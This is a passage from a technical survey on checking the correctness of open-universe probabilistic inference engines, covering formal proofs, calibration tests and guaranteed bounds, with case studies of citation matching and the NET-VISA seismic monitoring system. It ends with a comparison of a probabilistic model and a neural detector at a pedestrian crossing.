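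Stan is a more practical target because statisticians use it widely and its programs have a fixed set of parameters. *Compiling Stan to Generative Probabilistic Languages and Extension to Deep Probabilistic Programming* (2018) proves that a translation from a simplified Stan to a small generative language is correct. *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (2018) does the same for a translation into Stan from a more flexible variant. ProbCompCert, which Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan presented in 2023, gets closer to the code that actually runs, since it is a machine-checked compiler from a simplified Stan to optimised density code in C. An engine that calls this code still needs its own proof that it samples correctly.

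Proofs about samplers are less common. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee published formally verified samplers for programs with loops and conditioning in 2023. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) deals with drawing values from continuous distributions, a step most engines rely on.

Another group of methods checks whether a model and its proposal or guide are compatible. If a weight can be any positive number but the proposal only generates values between 0 and 1, the engine will never try a weight of 70. Alexander Lew and colleagues introduced trace types in 2020 to make inference with proposals and guides sound. Software can compare the trace types of the two programs before running either.

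Variational inference also has the opposite problem, because it assumes that the guide suggests only values the model allows. If the guide sometimes suggests a negative weight, the model's density there is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity and the evidence lower bound is useless. Wonyeol Lee and colleagues analysed such hidden assumptions for Pyro in 2020. According to Zaiser and colleagues, Lee's account of densities works only when all the basic distributions are continuous, which excludes models with a random number of objects.

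| Work | Language covered | What the proof is about | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOG's convergence theorem | Well-formed BLOG models | MCMC over partial worlds reaches the posterior in the limit | Paper |
| Arora and colleagues | BLOG-style models, for variables with finitely many values | Gibbs steps preserve the posterior | Paper |
| Trace types (Lew and colleagues) | Programs whose traces have types | Proposals and guides fit the model | Paper |
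| Lee and colleagues | First-order programs with continuous distributions | Assumptions behind variational inference | Paper |
| Zaiser and colleagues | Programs with fresh names and finite loops | Densities and cached updates are correct | Paper |
| Eberl and colleagues | A small functional language | Compiled densities are correct | Machine-checked |
| ProbCompCert | Simplified Stan | Compiled C code computes the program's density | Machine-checked |

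In this table, all the proofs designed for worlds with an unknown number of objects are pen-and-paper proofs. The machine-checked compilers cover simpler languages and produce densities, so no row describes an open-universe engine with a machine-checked proof from program to samples.

### Trusting the model but not the proposal

An engineer doesn't have to verify every part of an inference engine. The proposal can come from an unverified program, or from a neural network trained to predict the hidden facts from the evidence. As long as the engine corrects for the proposal's probabilities, a poor proposal doesn't change the answer in the limit.

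Importance sampling is the simplest example of this. The engine draws guesses from the proposal and weights each one by the model's density divided by the probability of proposing it. In the example of the flat upstairs, the posterior probabilities of two, three and four residents were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which came from normalizing the products 0.075, 0.075 and 0.0375. Suppose a network proposes two and three residents with probability 0.4995 each, and four with probability 0.001. A guess of four then gets a weight of 0.0375/0.001 = 37.5, while a guess of two or three gets about 0.15. On average, the large weight exactly compensates for how rarely the network proposes four.

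This protection holds only if the proposal can produce every outcome that has nonzero posterior probability. If the network never proposed four residents, the engine would converge to 50 per cent each for two and three. The weights must also use the true probability of proposing each outcome. If the engine recorded the probability of proposing four as 0.01 instead of 0.001, it would converge to 2.4 per cent for four residents instead of 20 per cent. Verified software should therefore calculate these probabilities from the proposal itself, much as SMCP3 generates the rest of a sampler from a proposal written as a probabilistic program.

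The same division works for Metropolis–Hastings, provided that the walk can still reach every relevant world and the proposal stays fixed during the run. The proposal enters the acceptance rule only through the *q* terms. If it keeps learning from the samples, the engineer needs a separate argument that the walk still converges.

Variational inference returns the fitted guide as its approximation to the posterior, so no later step corrects errors in the guide. An engineer can correct for these errors by using the guide as a proposal and weighting its samples.

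We still have to trust the code for the model's density, the proposal probabilities, and the weighting or acceptance rule. This is much less to trust than a whole neural network, but it guarantees only that the estimate converges to the right answer as the number of samples grows. With the network above, the right answer is 20 per cent, and almost no run of 100 samples comes close. There is a 90 per cent chance that no sample has four residents, in which case the engine reports a probability of zero. There is a 9 per cent chance that exactly one does, and its large weight then raises the reported probability to 72 per cent.

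## Bounding the error of a single answer

A correct engine can still give a badly wrong answer if someone uses its output before it has converged, as with the network that almost never proposed four residents. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser point out in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022) that we don't know how long an MCMC walk has to run, and that nothing guarantees a variational guide can get within a given distance of the posterior.

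The output is a poor guide to its own error. In *SPPL*, Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka (2020) used BLOG to estimate the probabilities of rare events by running a model repeatedly and counting how often each event occurred. The estimate for an event with a probability of about one in 1.9 million converged after 180 seconds. The estimate for a more likely event, at about one in 340,000, had not converged when the time ran out. Such estimates change little between occurrences of the event and jump at each one, so a steady estimate can be far from the true probability.

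### Comparing several runs

Convergence diagnostics are the evidence that takes the least extra computation, because they use only the samples the engine has already produced. The best known, R-hat, compares several chains, which are MCMC walks from different starting points. For long chains it is roughly √(1 + *B*/*W*), where *W* is the average variance within a chain and *B* is the variance of the chains' averages. Suppose four chains estimate a number of aircraft. Two average 3, two average 5, and each chain has a variance of 1. Then *B* is 1.33 and R-hat is 1.53, far above the usual threshold of about 1.01.

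A related figure, the effective sample size, estimates how many independent samples would give the same precision as the chain. If a chain of 10,000 steps has an effective sample size of only 20, the standard error of the tenant's 60 per cent is 11 percentage points, instead of the 0.5 that 10,000 independent samples would give.

Running several chains would reveal the problem with the engine that changes one die at a time when the total has to be 13. Each chain stays at its own first trace, so the chains disagree, whereas a single chain would look steady. But comparing chains cannot detect a region that all of them have missed. Suppose the posterior has two separate regions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and each of four chains settles in one of them with those probabilities. All four land in the larger region 41 per cent of the time. R-hat then wrongly indicates convergence, and the engine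 gives the larger region a probability of 1 instead of 0.8.

Diagnostics work for any program that yields samples, but in an open universe the engineer has to choose quantities that mean the same thing in every trace, such as the size of the fox in photograph B.

### Testing the engine on simulated data

Simulation-based calibration tests an engine on problems whose answers the engineer knows, because the model generated them. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The engineer draws the hidden facts from the prior, simulates data from them, and runs the engine to get, say, nine independent posterior samples. The rank is the number of samples that fall below the true value, from 0 to 9. Given the data, the true value is a draw from the posterior. If the engine is right, the true value and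 the nine samples are therefore ten draws from the same distribution, and each rank should turn up in 10 per cent of simulations. With whole numbers, such as a number of residents, the engineer has to break ties at random.

This test would catch the bug that makes the engine skip the case of four residents. One simulated flat in ten has four residents, and for those flats all nine samples are too low, so the rank is 9. In the other simulations the ranks are evenly spread, because the engine is correct for flats with up to three residents. Rank 9 therefore turns up about twice as often as any other. In 100 simulations it would appear about 19 times instead of 10, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 3.

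The histogram of ranks also helps identify the error. If the engine's posteriors are too wide, the true values tend to fall in the middle of the samples and the histogram has a hump. If the posteriors are too narrow, the ranks pile up at both ends. Correlated MCMC samples also cause spikes at the ends, so the engineer has to thin the samples first, or a correct engine may appear faulty.

The engineer needs many simulations because one proves very little. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that a correct 95 per cent interval misses the true value 5 per cent of the time. An engine whose intervals are far too wide would also pass a single test nearly always. The paper adds that repeated runs require substantially more computation.

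Even many simulations can miss large errors. An engine that ignored the data and returned samples from the prior would produce evenly spread ranks, since the true value also comes from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) is about how the choice of test quantity affects which errors show up. To catch the engine that ignores its data, the engineer could rank the samples by the probability they give to the simulated data instead of by the number of residents. The true value would then tend to rank too high.

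Calibration is also an average over all the data sets the model might produce. Talts and colleagues warn that it gives no guarantee for any single observation. An engine that fails only on data that turn up once in 10,000 simulations will probably pass a test of 1,000 simulations, even if the data being analyzed are of that kind.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) narrows the test to cases relevant to the data at hand. The engineer draws hidden facts from the posterior that the engine has just computed, simulates further data from them, runs the engine on both data sets together, and checks the ranks. However, the engine that skips four residents would pass, because it never draws a flat with four residents to be tested on. It behaves like a correct engine for a model in which flats have at most three. An engineer should therefore run both tests.

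### Estimating the distance to the posterior

*AIDE* (2017) presents an estimator of how far off a single answer is, which a rank histogram does not measure. It uses the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the divergence in both directions. Suppose the correct probabilities of two, three and four residents are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and an engine returns 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The symmetrised divergence is 0.081. A standard inequality limits the error in any probability to half the square root of that number, or 14 percentage points, and the largest error here is 10 points.

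Computing the divergence directly requires the probability that the engine returns a given output. For a sampler this is usually unknown, because many sequences of internal random choices can lead to the same output. AIDE therefore estimates the divergence using a second algorithm, which proposes internal choices that could have produced the output. On average the estimate is at least as large as the true divergence, and more runs of the second algorithm can bring that average closer to it. A single estimate can still be too low.

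The more serious problem is that AIDE measures the distance to a "gold-standard" algorithm instead of the posterior. If the gold standard also skips four residents, the estimated distance may be close to zero. The estimate is most trustworthy when an exact method can supply the gold standard, but then the engineer needs the estimate less. *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (2022) adapts AIDE to compare the data that two models predict, with a bound that tightens as inference improves.

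### Bounds that hold with certainty

None of these methods can rule out a large error. For some programs, an engineer can instead compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the right answer, even if the number of objects has no limit.

Suppose the number of foxes in a wood is *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so there are none with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, and so on. Each fox goes unphotographed by a camera with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the camera has photographed none. We want the probability that the wood has no foxes. We can list the cases up to two foxes and put all cases with three or more in one row.

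| Foxes | Prior | Chance of no photographs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.03125 |
| 3 or more | 0.125 | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 0.125 |

The first three products add up to 0.65625, so the marginal likelihood lies between 0.65625 and 0.78125. The probability of an empty wood is 0.5 divided by the marginal likelihood, so it lies between 0.640 and 0.762. Listing the cases up to five foxes narrows this to between 0.733 and 0.750. Each product is a quarter of the one before, so all the products add up to 2/3 and the exact answer is 0.75.

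Zaiser, Murawski and Ong automated this reasoning in a tool called Diabolo, which they present in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024). It follows each loop for a fixed number of passes and treats the remaining probability as unknown. They proved that the bounds always enclose the true posterior and that they converge to it if the program terminates almost surely. Their general rule is more conservative than the calculation above because it assumes that all the remaining probability could belong to the answer in question, which would raise the first upper bound from 0.762 to 0.952. We could exclude that possibility because a wood with three or more foxes is not empty.

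This method cannot put an upper limit on the average number of foxes, since the remaining 0.125 of probability might belong to woods with a million foxes. Diabolo's second method searches for a geometric sequence that stays above the whole distribution and shrinks by a fixed factor from one pass to the next. Such a sequence limits averages as well as the probabilities of very large numbers. The search succeeded on 37 of 43 benchmark programs, taking at most three seconds on each. For five of the other six, no such sequence exists, and the search timed out on the last.

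Diabolo handles only discrete programs. Its variables are non-negative integers, and its evidence must be a condition that is either true or false. Its language has no multiplication and no direct way to write a Poisson distribution, so Milch's urn would need awkward rewriting and the radar model cannot be expressed.

Continuous evidence is harder because densities can exceed one. If the unexplored runs have a total probability of 0.125, their contribution to the marginal likelihood may still exceed 0.125 or even be infinite. Beutner and colleagues addressed this with GuBPI, which runs a program on intervals instead of single numbers. It computes the lowest and highest possible weight for each combination of intervals and adds these up. For runs too long for it to follow, it derives a bound on their weight from the program's text.

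Their hardest example is to infer where a lost pedestrian's walk began. The pedestrian starts between 0 and 3 km from home and walks up to 1 km at a time in random directions along a road until reaching home. A step counter, accurate to about 0.1 km, shows a total of 1.1 km. For runs whose first random number lies between 0.1 and 0.2, GuBPI calculates that the pedestrian starts between 0.3 and 0.6 km from home. The weight of any run is at most about 4, the peak height of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

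Two standard engines, Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (an MCMC method that follows gradients) and Anglican's importance sampling, gave clearly different answers to this problem. GuBPI's bounds, which took 84 minutes to compute, ruled out Pyro's answer and were consistent with Anglican's. Simulation-based calibration of the Pyro engine was inconclusive after 32 hours, and would have needed more than 300 hours with enough thinning. According to Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, Pyro's implementation seems to assume that every run makes the same number of random choices, but open-universe programs are designed to let that number vary.

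The width of the bounds varies greatly from one program to another. Diabolo's figures below are averages, and GuBPI's are probabilities.

| Problem | Tool | Bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws of a die until the first six, given that every throw was even (exact answer 1.5) | Diabolo | 1.499 to 1.501 | 0.15 s |
| Purchases needed to collect five different coupons (exact answer 11.417) | Diabolo | 11.41 to 11.56 | 48 s |
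| Random walk in three dimensions | Diabolo | 9.443 to 685,000 | 290 s |
| "Tug-of-war" benchmark | GuBPI | 0.6134 to 0.6135 | 0.72 s |
| Hardest query about the "ex-fig6" benchmark | GuBPI | 0.8682 to 0.9666 | 27 s |

Diabolo's simpler method solved the die problem in 0.0008 seconds, while GuBPI took 156 seconds to reach the same bounds. GuBPI accepts far more programs, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of random choices. It took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional mixture model and four hours on the two-dimensional version, for which calibration was faster. Beutner and colleagues recommend GuBPI mainly for unit tests of inference software, and I think they are right. A small program like the pedestrian example can expose an engine's hidden assumption, though passing such a test does not bound the engine's error on a large model.

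The proofs also apply to the method, not to the code that implements it. On at least three benchmark queries, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool that also claimed guaranteed bounds. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

### Exact answers for restricted programs

If the language is restricted enough, an engine can return the exact posterior. SPPL, a system by Saad and colleagues, translates a program into a graph of sums and products. A sum mixes alternatives with given probabilities, and a product combines independent parts. Conditioning on any event expressible in the language produces another graph of the same kind. The graph can be much smaller than a list of cases because SPPL stores repeated parts only once. In a model of a process with 100 time steps, storing them once reduced the graph from about 29 quadrillion nodes to 1,787.

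Saad and colleagues used SPPL to check whether hiring decisions were fair. A decision program passes if qualified applicants from a minority are almost as likely to be hired as other qualified applicants. The first probability divided by the second must exceed 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. If the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.30, the ratio is 0.9, which passes with a tolerance of 0.15 and fails with 0.05.

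The team tested five decision trees, each under three models of the applicant population. SPPL took between 0.01 and 0.12 seconds per task. Two earlier tools that approximate the ratio, FairSquare and VeriFair, reached the same verdicts as SPPL on every task they finished. FairSquare took up to 264 seconds and timed out once, while VeriFair took up to 152 seconds. Two of the trees were fair under one population model and unfair under the other two. SPPL's exact calculation therefore shows whether a tree is fair under a given population model, but not whether that model is right.

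SPPL achieves exactness by restricting the models it can express. It rules out unbounded loops, calculations that combine several random numbers, and arbitrary priors on continuous parameters. These restrictions exclude neural networks, regression with unknown real coefficients, and models with no limit on the number of objects. The 15 fairness tasks were a third of the original benchmark set, and SPPL could not express the rest, which involved neural networks and support-vector machines.

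Engineers can fit an open-universe model into an exact engine by setting a maximum number of objects, but this changes the model. Beutner and colleagues found programs in the repository of PSI, another exact engine, that cut off loops at a fixed depth. One posterior had a spike at 10 only because the loop stopped there. If we capped the foxes at two and moved the remaining prior probability to two foxes, an exact engine would return 0.727 instead of 0.75 for the probability of an empty wood. Diabolo's bounds avoid this error because they include the probability beyond the cut-off.

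### Bounds in polynomial time, without independence

In *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes*, the paper that adds generic names for unmentioned objects, the user writes constraints instead of a program. The algorithm then computes bounds on a probability or an average that hold for every distribution satisfying those constraints. For example, if 20 per cent of people have a heart rate of at least 100 and everyone has a heart rate of at least 60, the average is at least 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68.

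To prove such a bound, the algorithm assumes the bound is false and looks for a contradiction. It multiplies the constraints by factors such as sums of squares, which are never negative, and adds the results. If the constraints hold, this sum cannot be negative on average. If the algorithm finds a sum that equals −1, no distribution can satisfy the constraints and violate the bound, so the bound holds.

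The running time is polynomial in the number of named objects and rules if the user fixes the degree of the polynomials and the number of variables in each rule. With ten named people, three generic names and rules about three people at a time, the algorithm considers at most 13³ = 2,197 ways to fill in a rule. Earlier methods for open universes were known to be tractable only for certain rules with two variables.

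Some questions remain hard despite the polynomial running time, because nobody knows in advance what degree a proof will need and the general problem is intractable. If the chosen degree is too low, the bounds are still valid but may be loose. The algorithm is guaranteed to find every contradiction provable at the chosen degree only if all quantities have known limits. The paper reports no experiments, so the algorithm's speed in practice is unknown.

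The greatest limit on expressiveness is that the constraints cannot express that two events are independent. In the fox example, if we know only that each fox escapes the camera with probability 0.5, the probability that the wood is empty could be anything from 0.667 to 0.800. More computation cannot narrow that range, because every value in it belongs to some distribution that satisfies the constraints.

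## Systems built on open-universe models: citation matching and nuclear-test monitoring

The tools that guarantee bounds can handle only small programs. Researchers have also applied open-universe models to problems with thousands of unknown objects, where the evidence for the answers comes mainly from comparing them with what people later established.

### Matching citations to papers

In 2002 the search engine CiteSeer listed over 120 different books by Russell and Peter Norvig. It had counted differently worded citations of the same textbook as separate books. Citation matching is the problem of deciding which citations refer to the same work.

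Pasula, Marthi and colleagues (2003), in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, treated cited papers and their authors as unknown objects. In their model, authors have names, papers have titles, and a citation combines these in some format, with a small chance that each letter or word is dropped, changed or added. The team took the frequencies of names from the 1990 US census, the words in titles from a bibliography of AI papers, and the formats from 500 hand-labelled citations.

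As with two draws from the urn, the prior probability that two citations refer to the same paper depends on how many papers there are. With 10,000 papers, each equally likely to be cited, it is 1/10,000. Two nearly identical titles are easily enough evidence to outweigh that low prior.

The inference engine used Metropolis–Hastings. At each step it took two groups of citations and randomly reassigned their members to two new groups. Most pairs of groups have nothing in common, so the team used a quick comparison of words to pick pairs that might. The acceptance rule corrected for this way of choosing pairs.

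Russell reports in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that the model's error rate was two to three times lower than CiteSeer's on four standard test sets. Each set had several hundred citations, and a paper counted as correct only if the program grouped all its citations perfectly. Pasula and colleagues wrote their own version of CiteSeer's matching method for the comparison, so the result applies to that method and not to the live service.

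Their program also mistakenly put several citations of the Russell and Norvig textbook in a separate group, as if they referred to another book, because they shared the same unlikely errors. The model assumes that errors in different citations are independent. If one citation in 1,000 contained a particular misprint, the probability of three citations all containing it would be only one in a billion, and a second book with an odd title could easily be more probable. But authors copy citations from each other's reference lists. The team recognized that the model left this out and suggested adding an attribute that records where a citation was copied from.

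### The problem of monitoring a test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but will enter into force only after 44 named states have all ratified it. CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, already runs a worldwide monitoring network and had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations by the end of 2025.

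Most of the stations record waves in rock, water or air. Software flags a detection when a signal rises far enough above the recent background, and records the signal's time, strength and direction. One earthquake sends out several types of wave that travel at different speeds, so it may cause several detections at one station, while another station may detect nothing. Russell says about 90 per cent of detections are false alarms.

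The next step, network processing, is to work out which events happened and which detections each caused. CTBTO has used a program called Global Association (GA) for this since 2001. GA divides the Earth's surface into cells and looks for combinations of detections that fit an event in each cell. Its third and most complete automatic bulletin is ready six hours after the signals arrive. Analysts then remove false events, correct others and add events the software missed.

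### What NET-VISA assumes

NET-VISA, which Russell developed with Nimar Arora and Erik Sudderth, replaces GA's rules with a generative model. The number of events and their times, locations, depths and magnitudes are all unknown. Each event produces at most one detection per wave type at each station, and stations also produce false alarms. Some of these assumptions come from physics and others from historical data.

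| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Where natural events happen | Ten years of a global earthquake catalogue |
| Where explosions happen | Equally likely anywhere on Earth |
| When a wave should reach a station | A standard physical model of how waves travel through the Earth, with regional corrections |
| How far measured times and directions stray from the prediction | Fitted for each station and wave type to events that analysts have reviewed |
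| Whether a station detects a wave | Depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance, fitted to past detections |
| False alarms | A separate rate for each station |

To decide whether to include an event, NET-VISA compares the probability of the detections with and without it. Suppose an event of a certain size and place should be detected at three stations with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and each station has a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm at the expected moment. The first two stations have detections at that moment and the third has none. The first detection is then 90 times as probable if the event happened as if it didn't, the second is 80 times as probable, and the lack of a detection at the third is half as probable. Together, these results are 90 × 80 × 0.5 = 3,600 times as probable with the event as without it.

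If the prior odds of such an event were one to 10,000, the final ratio would be 0.36, and the software should leave the event out. A matching detection at a fourth station, with a probability of 0.6, would multiply the ratio by 60 to give 21.6, and the software should then include the event.

The CTBTO's database stores a score for each event and for each detection assigned to it, so an analyst who doubts an event can see which detections support it and how strongly. The analyst can also look up the assumptions behind each factor, such as a station's false-alarm rate.

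One assumption that worried evaluators was the map of past earthquakes, which would lower the score of a secret test in a place where earthquakes are rare. They checked this with North Korea's test of February 2013. On a logarithmic scale, the event scored 821.5 in total, with its location contributing −12.7. Even the least likely location in that year's data contributed only −23.8, so the map could not have made the system miss this explosion. A weak test that only a few stations detected would have a much smaller margin.

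Nimar Arora, Geeta Arora and colleagues tested the same assumption by replacing the map with a uniform distribution. NET-VISA found more of the events in the analysts' bulletins but also produced very many spurious ones. The experiment was easy to define because the location prior is a separate part of the model.

### Does NET-VISA find more real events?

The best-known comparison covers 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009. According to Russell, the existing automatic bulletin missed 27.4 per cent of them (about 7,500), and NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent (about 3,000).

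In his article, Russell does not explain how anyone established which events were real. The most likely standard is the analysts' own bulletin, which listed events in numbers of a similar order (42,782 of all sizes in 2013) and which CTBTO has used in later comparisons. This standard would favor GA in one way, because analysts start from GA's list. An event on that list has a better chance of reaching their bulletin, and a real event that only NET-VISA finds counts as a false alarm. The standard could also favor NET-VISA, which learns from the same bulletin and may pick up the analysts' habits.

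Some regions have dense local networks that record small events much better than CTBTO's global one. Russell reports that, judged by these networks, NET-VISA finds up to 50 per cent more real events than the analysts' final bulletins contain. The 50 per cent figure presumably comes from the most favourable comparison, so the typical gain may be smaller. CTBTO also compared the bulletins for 2013 with an independent list of events whose locations are known to within 5 kilometres. NET-VISA recovered more of these events than either GA or the analysts did.

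In another test, analysts examined 116 events that NET-VISA had found in three days of data but that were missing from their finished bulletin. They accepted 42 (36 per cent) as real. Only six of the 42 met the criteria for CTBTO's published bulletin, which requires detections at three or more primary stations.

NET-VISA's location estimate for the 2013 North Korean nuclear test was 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance. This is impressive for a global network, but the result comes from a single well-recorded explosion, and the device may not have exploded at the entrance.

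### From prototype to daily use

Moore (2015), in *Signal-based Bayesian Monitoring*, described NET-VISA as "recently recommended for production deployment", and Russell wrote the same year that CTBTO intended to deploy it as soon as possible. CTBTO started running it alongside GA in July 2017. Since January 2018, all analysts have reviewed GA's events first and then used a "NET-VISA button" to see the events only NET-VISA found.

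From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic bulletin contained 86 per cent of the events in the published bulletin, against 70 per cent for GA's. Of the events in the automatic bulletins, 53 per cent of NET-VISA's and 56 per cent of GA's did not appear in the published bulletin, though some of these were real events too small to qualify. By then, analysts were using suggestions from both programs, so the published bulletin was not an independent standard for either.

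In a longer comparison, analysts confirmed 4.6 per cent more events in the 1,200 days after they began using the button than in the 1,200 days before. Natural variation in seismic activity could have contributed to the rise, although the comparison included an earlier 1,200-day period to help rule this out. NET-VISA did slightly worse than GA on events deeper than 300 km, possibly because of its assumptions about depth, but there were few such events.

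Adoption has been gradual. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that NET-VISA was still being tested in a full copy of the operational system. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) reports that by September 2025 CTBTO was adding NET-VISA's events to its automatic bulletins, the Standard Event Lists. This wording suggests that NET-VISA still supplements GA rather than replacing it.

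The same team wants to retrain NET-VISA less often. The version that analysts began using in 2018 refits many of its distributions every week to the latest 60 days of the analysts' bulletin, so an expert who approves those distributions in March has not seen the ones in use in May. The bulletin also now includes events that NET-VISA suggested, so the software partly learns from its own output. Shashkin and colleagues add that errors during training could interrupt operations. They propose fitting the distributions to about ten years of data and keeping them for a year or longer. This would give reviewers a stable model to examine, but the model would respond more slowly if a station's behaviour changed.

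### SIG-VISA and the signals below the threshold

NET-VISA receives only the detections that the station software has already picked out, so it cannot recover a weak signal that stays below the threshold at every station. In *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Moore and Russell (2017) introduced SIG-VISA, which models how an event produces the whole recorded waveform. Several signals that are each too weak to trigger a detection can therefore together provide good evidence of an event.

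The shape of a waveform depends on the rock it passed through, which nobody knows in enough detail. SIG-VISA therefore uses waveforms from earlier events to predict those from new events nearby, which tend to be similar. Where there are no earlier events, it uses a simple outline of how a signal rises and fades. On data from the western United States, Moore and Russell recovered three times as many events as previous work and reduced the average location error by a factor of four.

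Those results come from one region with plenty of earthquakes to learn from. Detailed waveforms would help less at a test site without earlier events. In 2020, SIG-VISA was still a research project, while NET-VISA was in daily use. *Leveraging Full-Waveform Simulations to Learn Featured-Based Models for Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes a later alternative that predicts selected features of the waveform instead of the full waveform. This avoids computationally demanding simulations during inference and makes the answer less sensitive to assumptions about the Earth's structure.

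Moore, Meyers and colleagues (2017), in *Initial Evaluations of Signal-based Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis (SIGVISA)*, state that one advantage of such systems is that an explicit model "directly encodes scientific understanding". SIG-VISA encodes understanding of more of the process than NET-VISA does, but this also gives seismologists more assumptions to check.

### A tailored search without a general guarantee

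Russell published a simplified version of NET-VISA's model in BLOG, but the real system doesn't use BLOG's general engine, which would be too slow. It uses a search designed for this problem:

1. It treats each detection as a possible first wave from a new event, and proposes events that would explain it.
2. It reassigns detections to the events that explain them best.
3. For each event, it tries 100 random changes to the location, depth, time and magnitude within set limits, and selects the best.
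4. After repeating the second and third steps, it deletes events whose scores are too low.

NET-VISA's search returns one list of events, intended to be the most probable one. Shashkin and colleagues call the algorithm "heuristic", and BLOG's convergence theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't MCMC. The citation-matching program was also tailored to its problem, but only in its proposals, and its acceptance rule corrected for those. NET-VISA's search has no such correction and can return a list that is less probable than one it never tried.

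Even a perfect search for the most probable list of events would leave out useful information. Suppose there are ten doubtful events, each with an independent 0.4 probability of being real. The most probable list contains none of them, although on average four are real and the chance that at least one is real exceeds 99 per cent. When the CTBTO chose how much data to train NET-VISA on, it treated a false alarm as one-tenth as bad as a missed event. Under that weighting, it would be worth showing analysts any event with a probability above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The most probable list is therefore a poor fit for monitoring, where missing an explosion is the worse mistake.

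The explicit model helps engineers find out why an event is missing. When an analyst adds an event that the system missed, engineers can score the list of events with and without it. If the score is higher with the event, the search failed to find a better explanation. If it is lower, the model's assumptions or the analyst may be wrong. Engineers can score events found by GA in the same way. But this method only compares lists that have already been proposed, so it cannot show that the search found the best one.

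NET-VISA appears to have no published formal verification. Its evaluations consist of tests on past data, reviews by analysts and operational experience. Proving that the software computes its scores correctly would be a more modest goal than verifying the whole system, and it would make the comparison of lists more trustworthy. It would not show that the search had considered every event worth reporting.

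## What an engineer can inspect in a model and in a trained network

An engineer can look up the false-alarm rate that NET-VISA uses for a station. A neural network trained on the same signals would have no entry for that rate, although its weights define an exact function from inputs to outputs.

A trained network has no stated relation between its inner parts and things in the world. Its designers specify the inputs, such as an image, and the outputs, such as a box around a person. Training sets the numbers in between, and nobody decides what any of them stands for. In a probabilistic program, the engineer also defines the variables between input and output, such as the number of pedestrians and whether a given pedestrian is out of sight. The program specifies how each variable affects the others, but this doesn't guarantee that the variables match what is on a real street.

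### One crossing, two designs

A parked van hides part of a pedestrian crossing, and an approaching car has to decide whether to slow down. In simplified BLOG notation, a small model of the scene looks like this:

```
1  #Pedestrian ~ Categorical(0: 0.6, 1: 0.3, 2: 0.1);
2  BehindVan(p) ~ Bernoulli(0.25);
3  Detected(p) ~ if BehindVan(p) then false else Bernoulli(0.8);
4  FalseAlarm ~ Bernoulli(0.1);
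5  Reports = #{Pedestrian p: Detected(p)} + (1 if FalseAlarm else 0);
```

The camera cannot detect anyone behind the van. It detects a pedestrian in the open with probability 0.8, and it adds one false report with probability 0.1.

A network for the same job takes the image and returns boxes around the people in it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2 that is about the right size. It takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels, divides it into a 13 × 13 grid and returns five boxes for each cell, or 845 in all. Each box comes with 25 numbers for its position, its class and the network's confidence.

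The two designs can be used together. In a real car, a network would probably produce the camera reports that the model takes as evidence.

### Reading an assumption and asking about someone unseen

An engineer can read the model's assumption about the van in line 2, which places each pedestrian behind the van with probability one quarter. Someone who knows the street can object that the figure is too low. Assumptions that follow from the form of a line are easier to miss. For example, line 2 applies to each pedestrian separately, so the model treats the positions of a parent and child as independent.

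The detector has no line about vans, but an engineer can show it photographs of people partly behind vehicles and measure how many of those people it finds. An engineer can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's inner numbers whether a person is partly hidden. A probe takes little compute to train, but the engineer has to choose the concept in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) notes that a probe may also recover information that the network encodes but does not use.

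Suppose the camera reports exactly one person, and we want to know whether somebody is behind the van. A pedestrian produces a report with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The chance of exactly one report is 0.1 with no pedestrians, 0.58 with one and 0.448 with two. Weighting these by the prior gives a marginal likelihood of 0.2788. The cases with somebody behind the van contribute 0.0359 of that, so the probability that somebody is there is 0.0359/0.2788, or 13 per cent.

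The detector's output doesn't answer this question, because it contains only boxes around what is visible. Its developers could add an output for hidden people and train it on recordings that show who later stepped out from behind a van. With enough recordings, the detector might well be more accurate than the five-line model, whose numbers are rough. But each new question of this kind needs new training data, whereas engineers can already use the model to answer any question about its variables. For example, the chance that the crossing is empty and the report is false is 0.06/0.2788, or 22 per cent.

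### Tracing an answer

The 13 per cent is a sum over possible worlds, so an engineer can break it down into the different ways somebody could be behind the van.

| What happened | Probability together with one report | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
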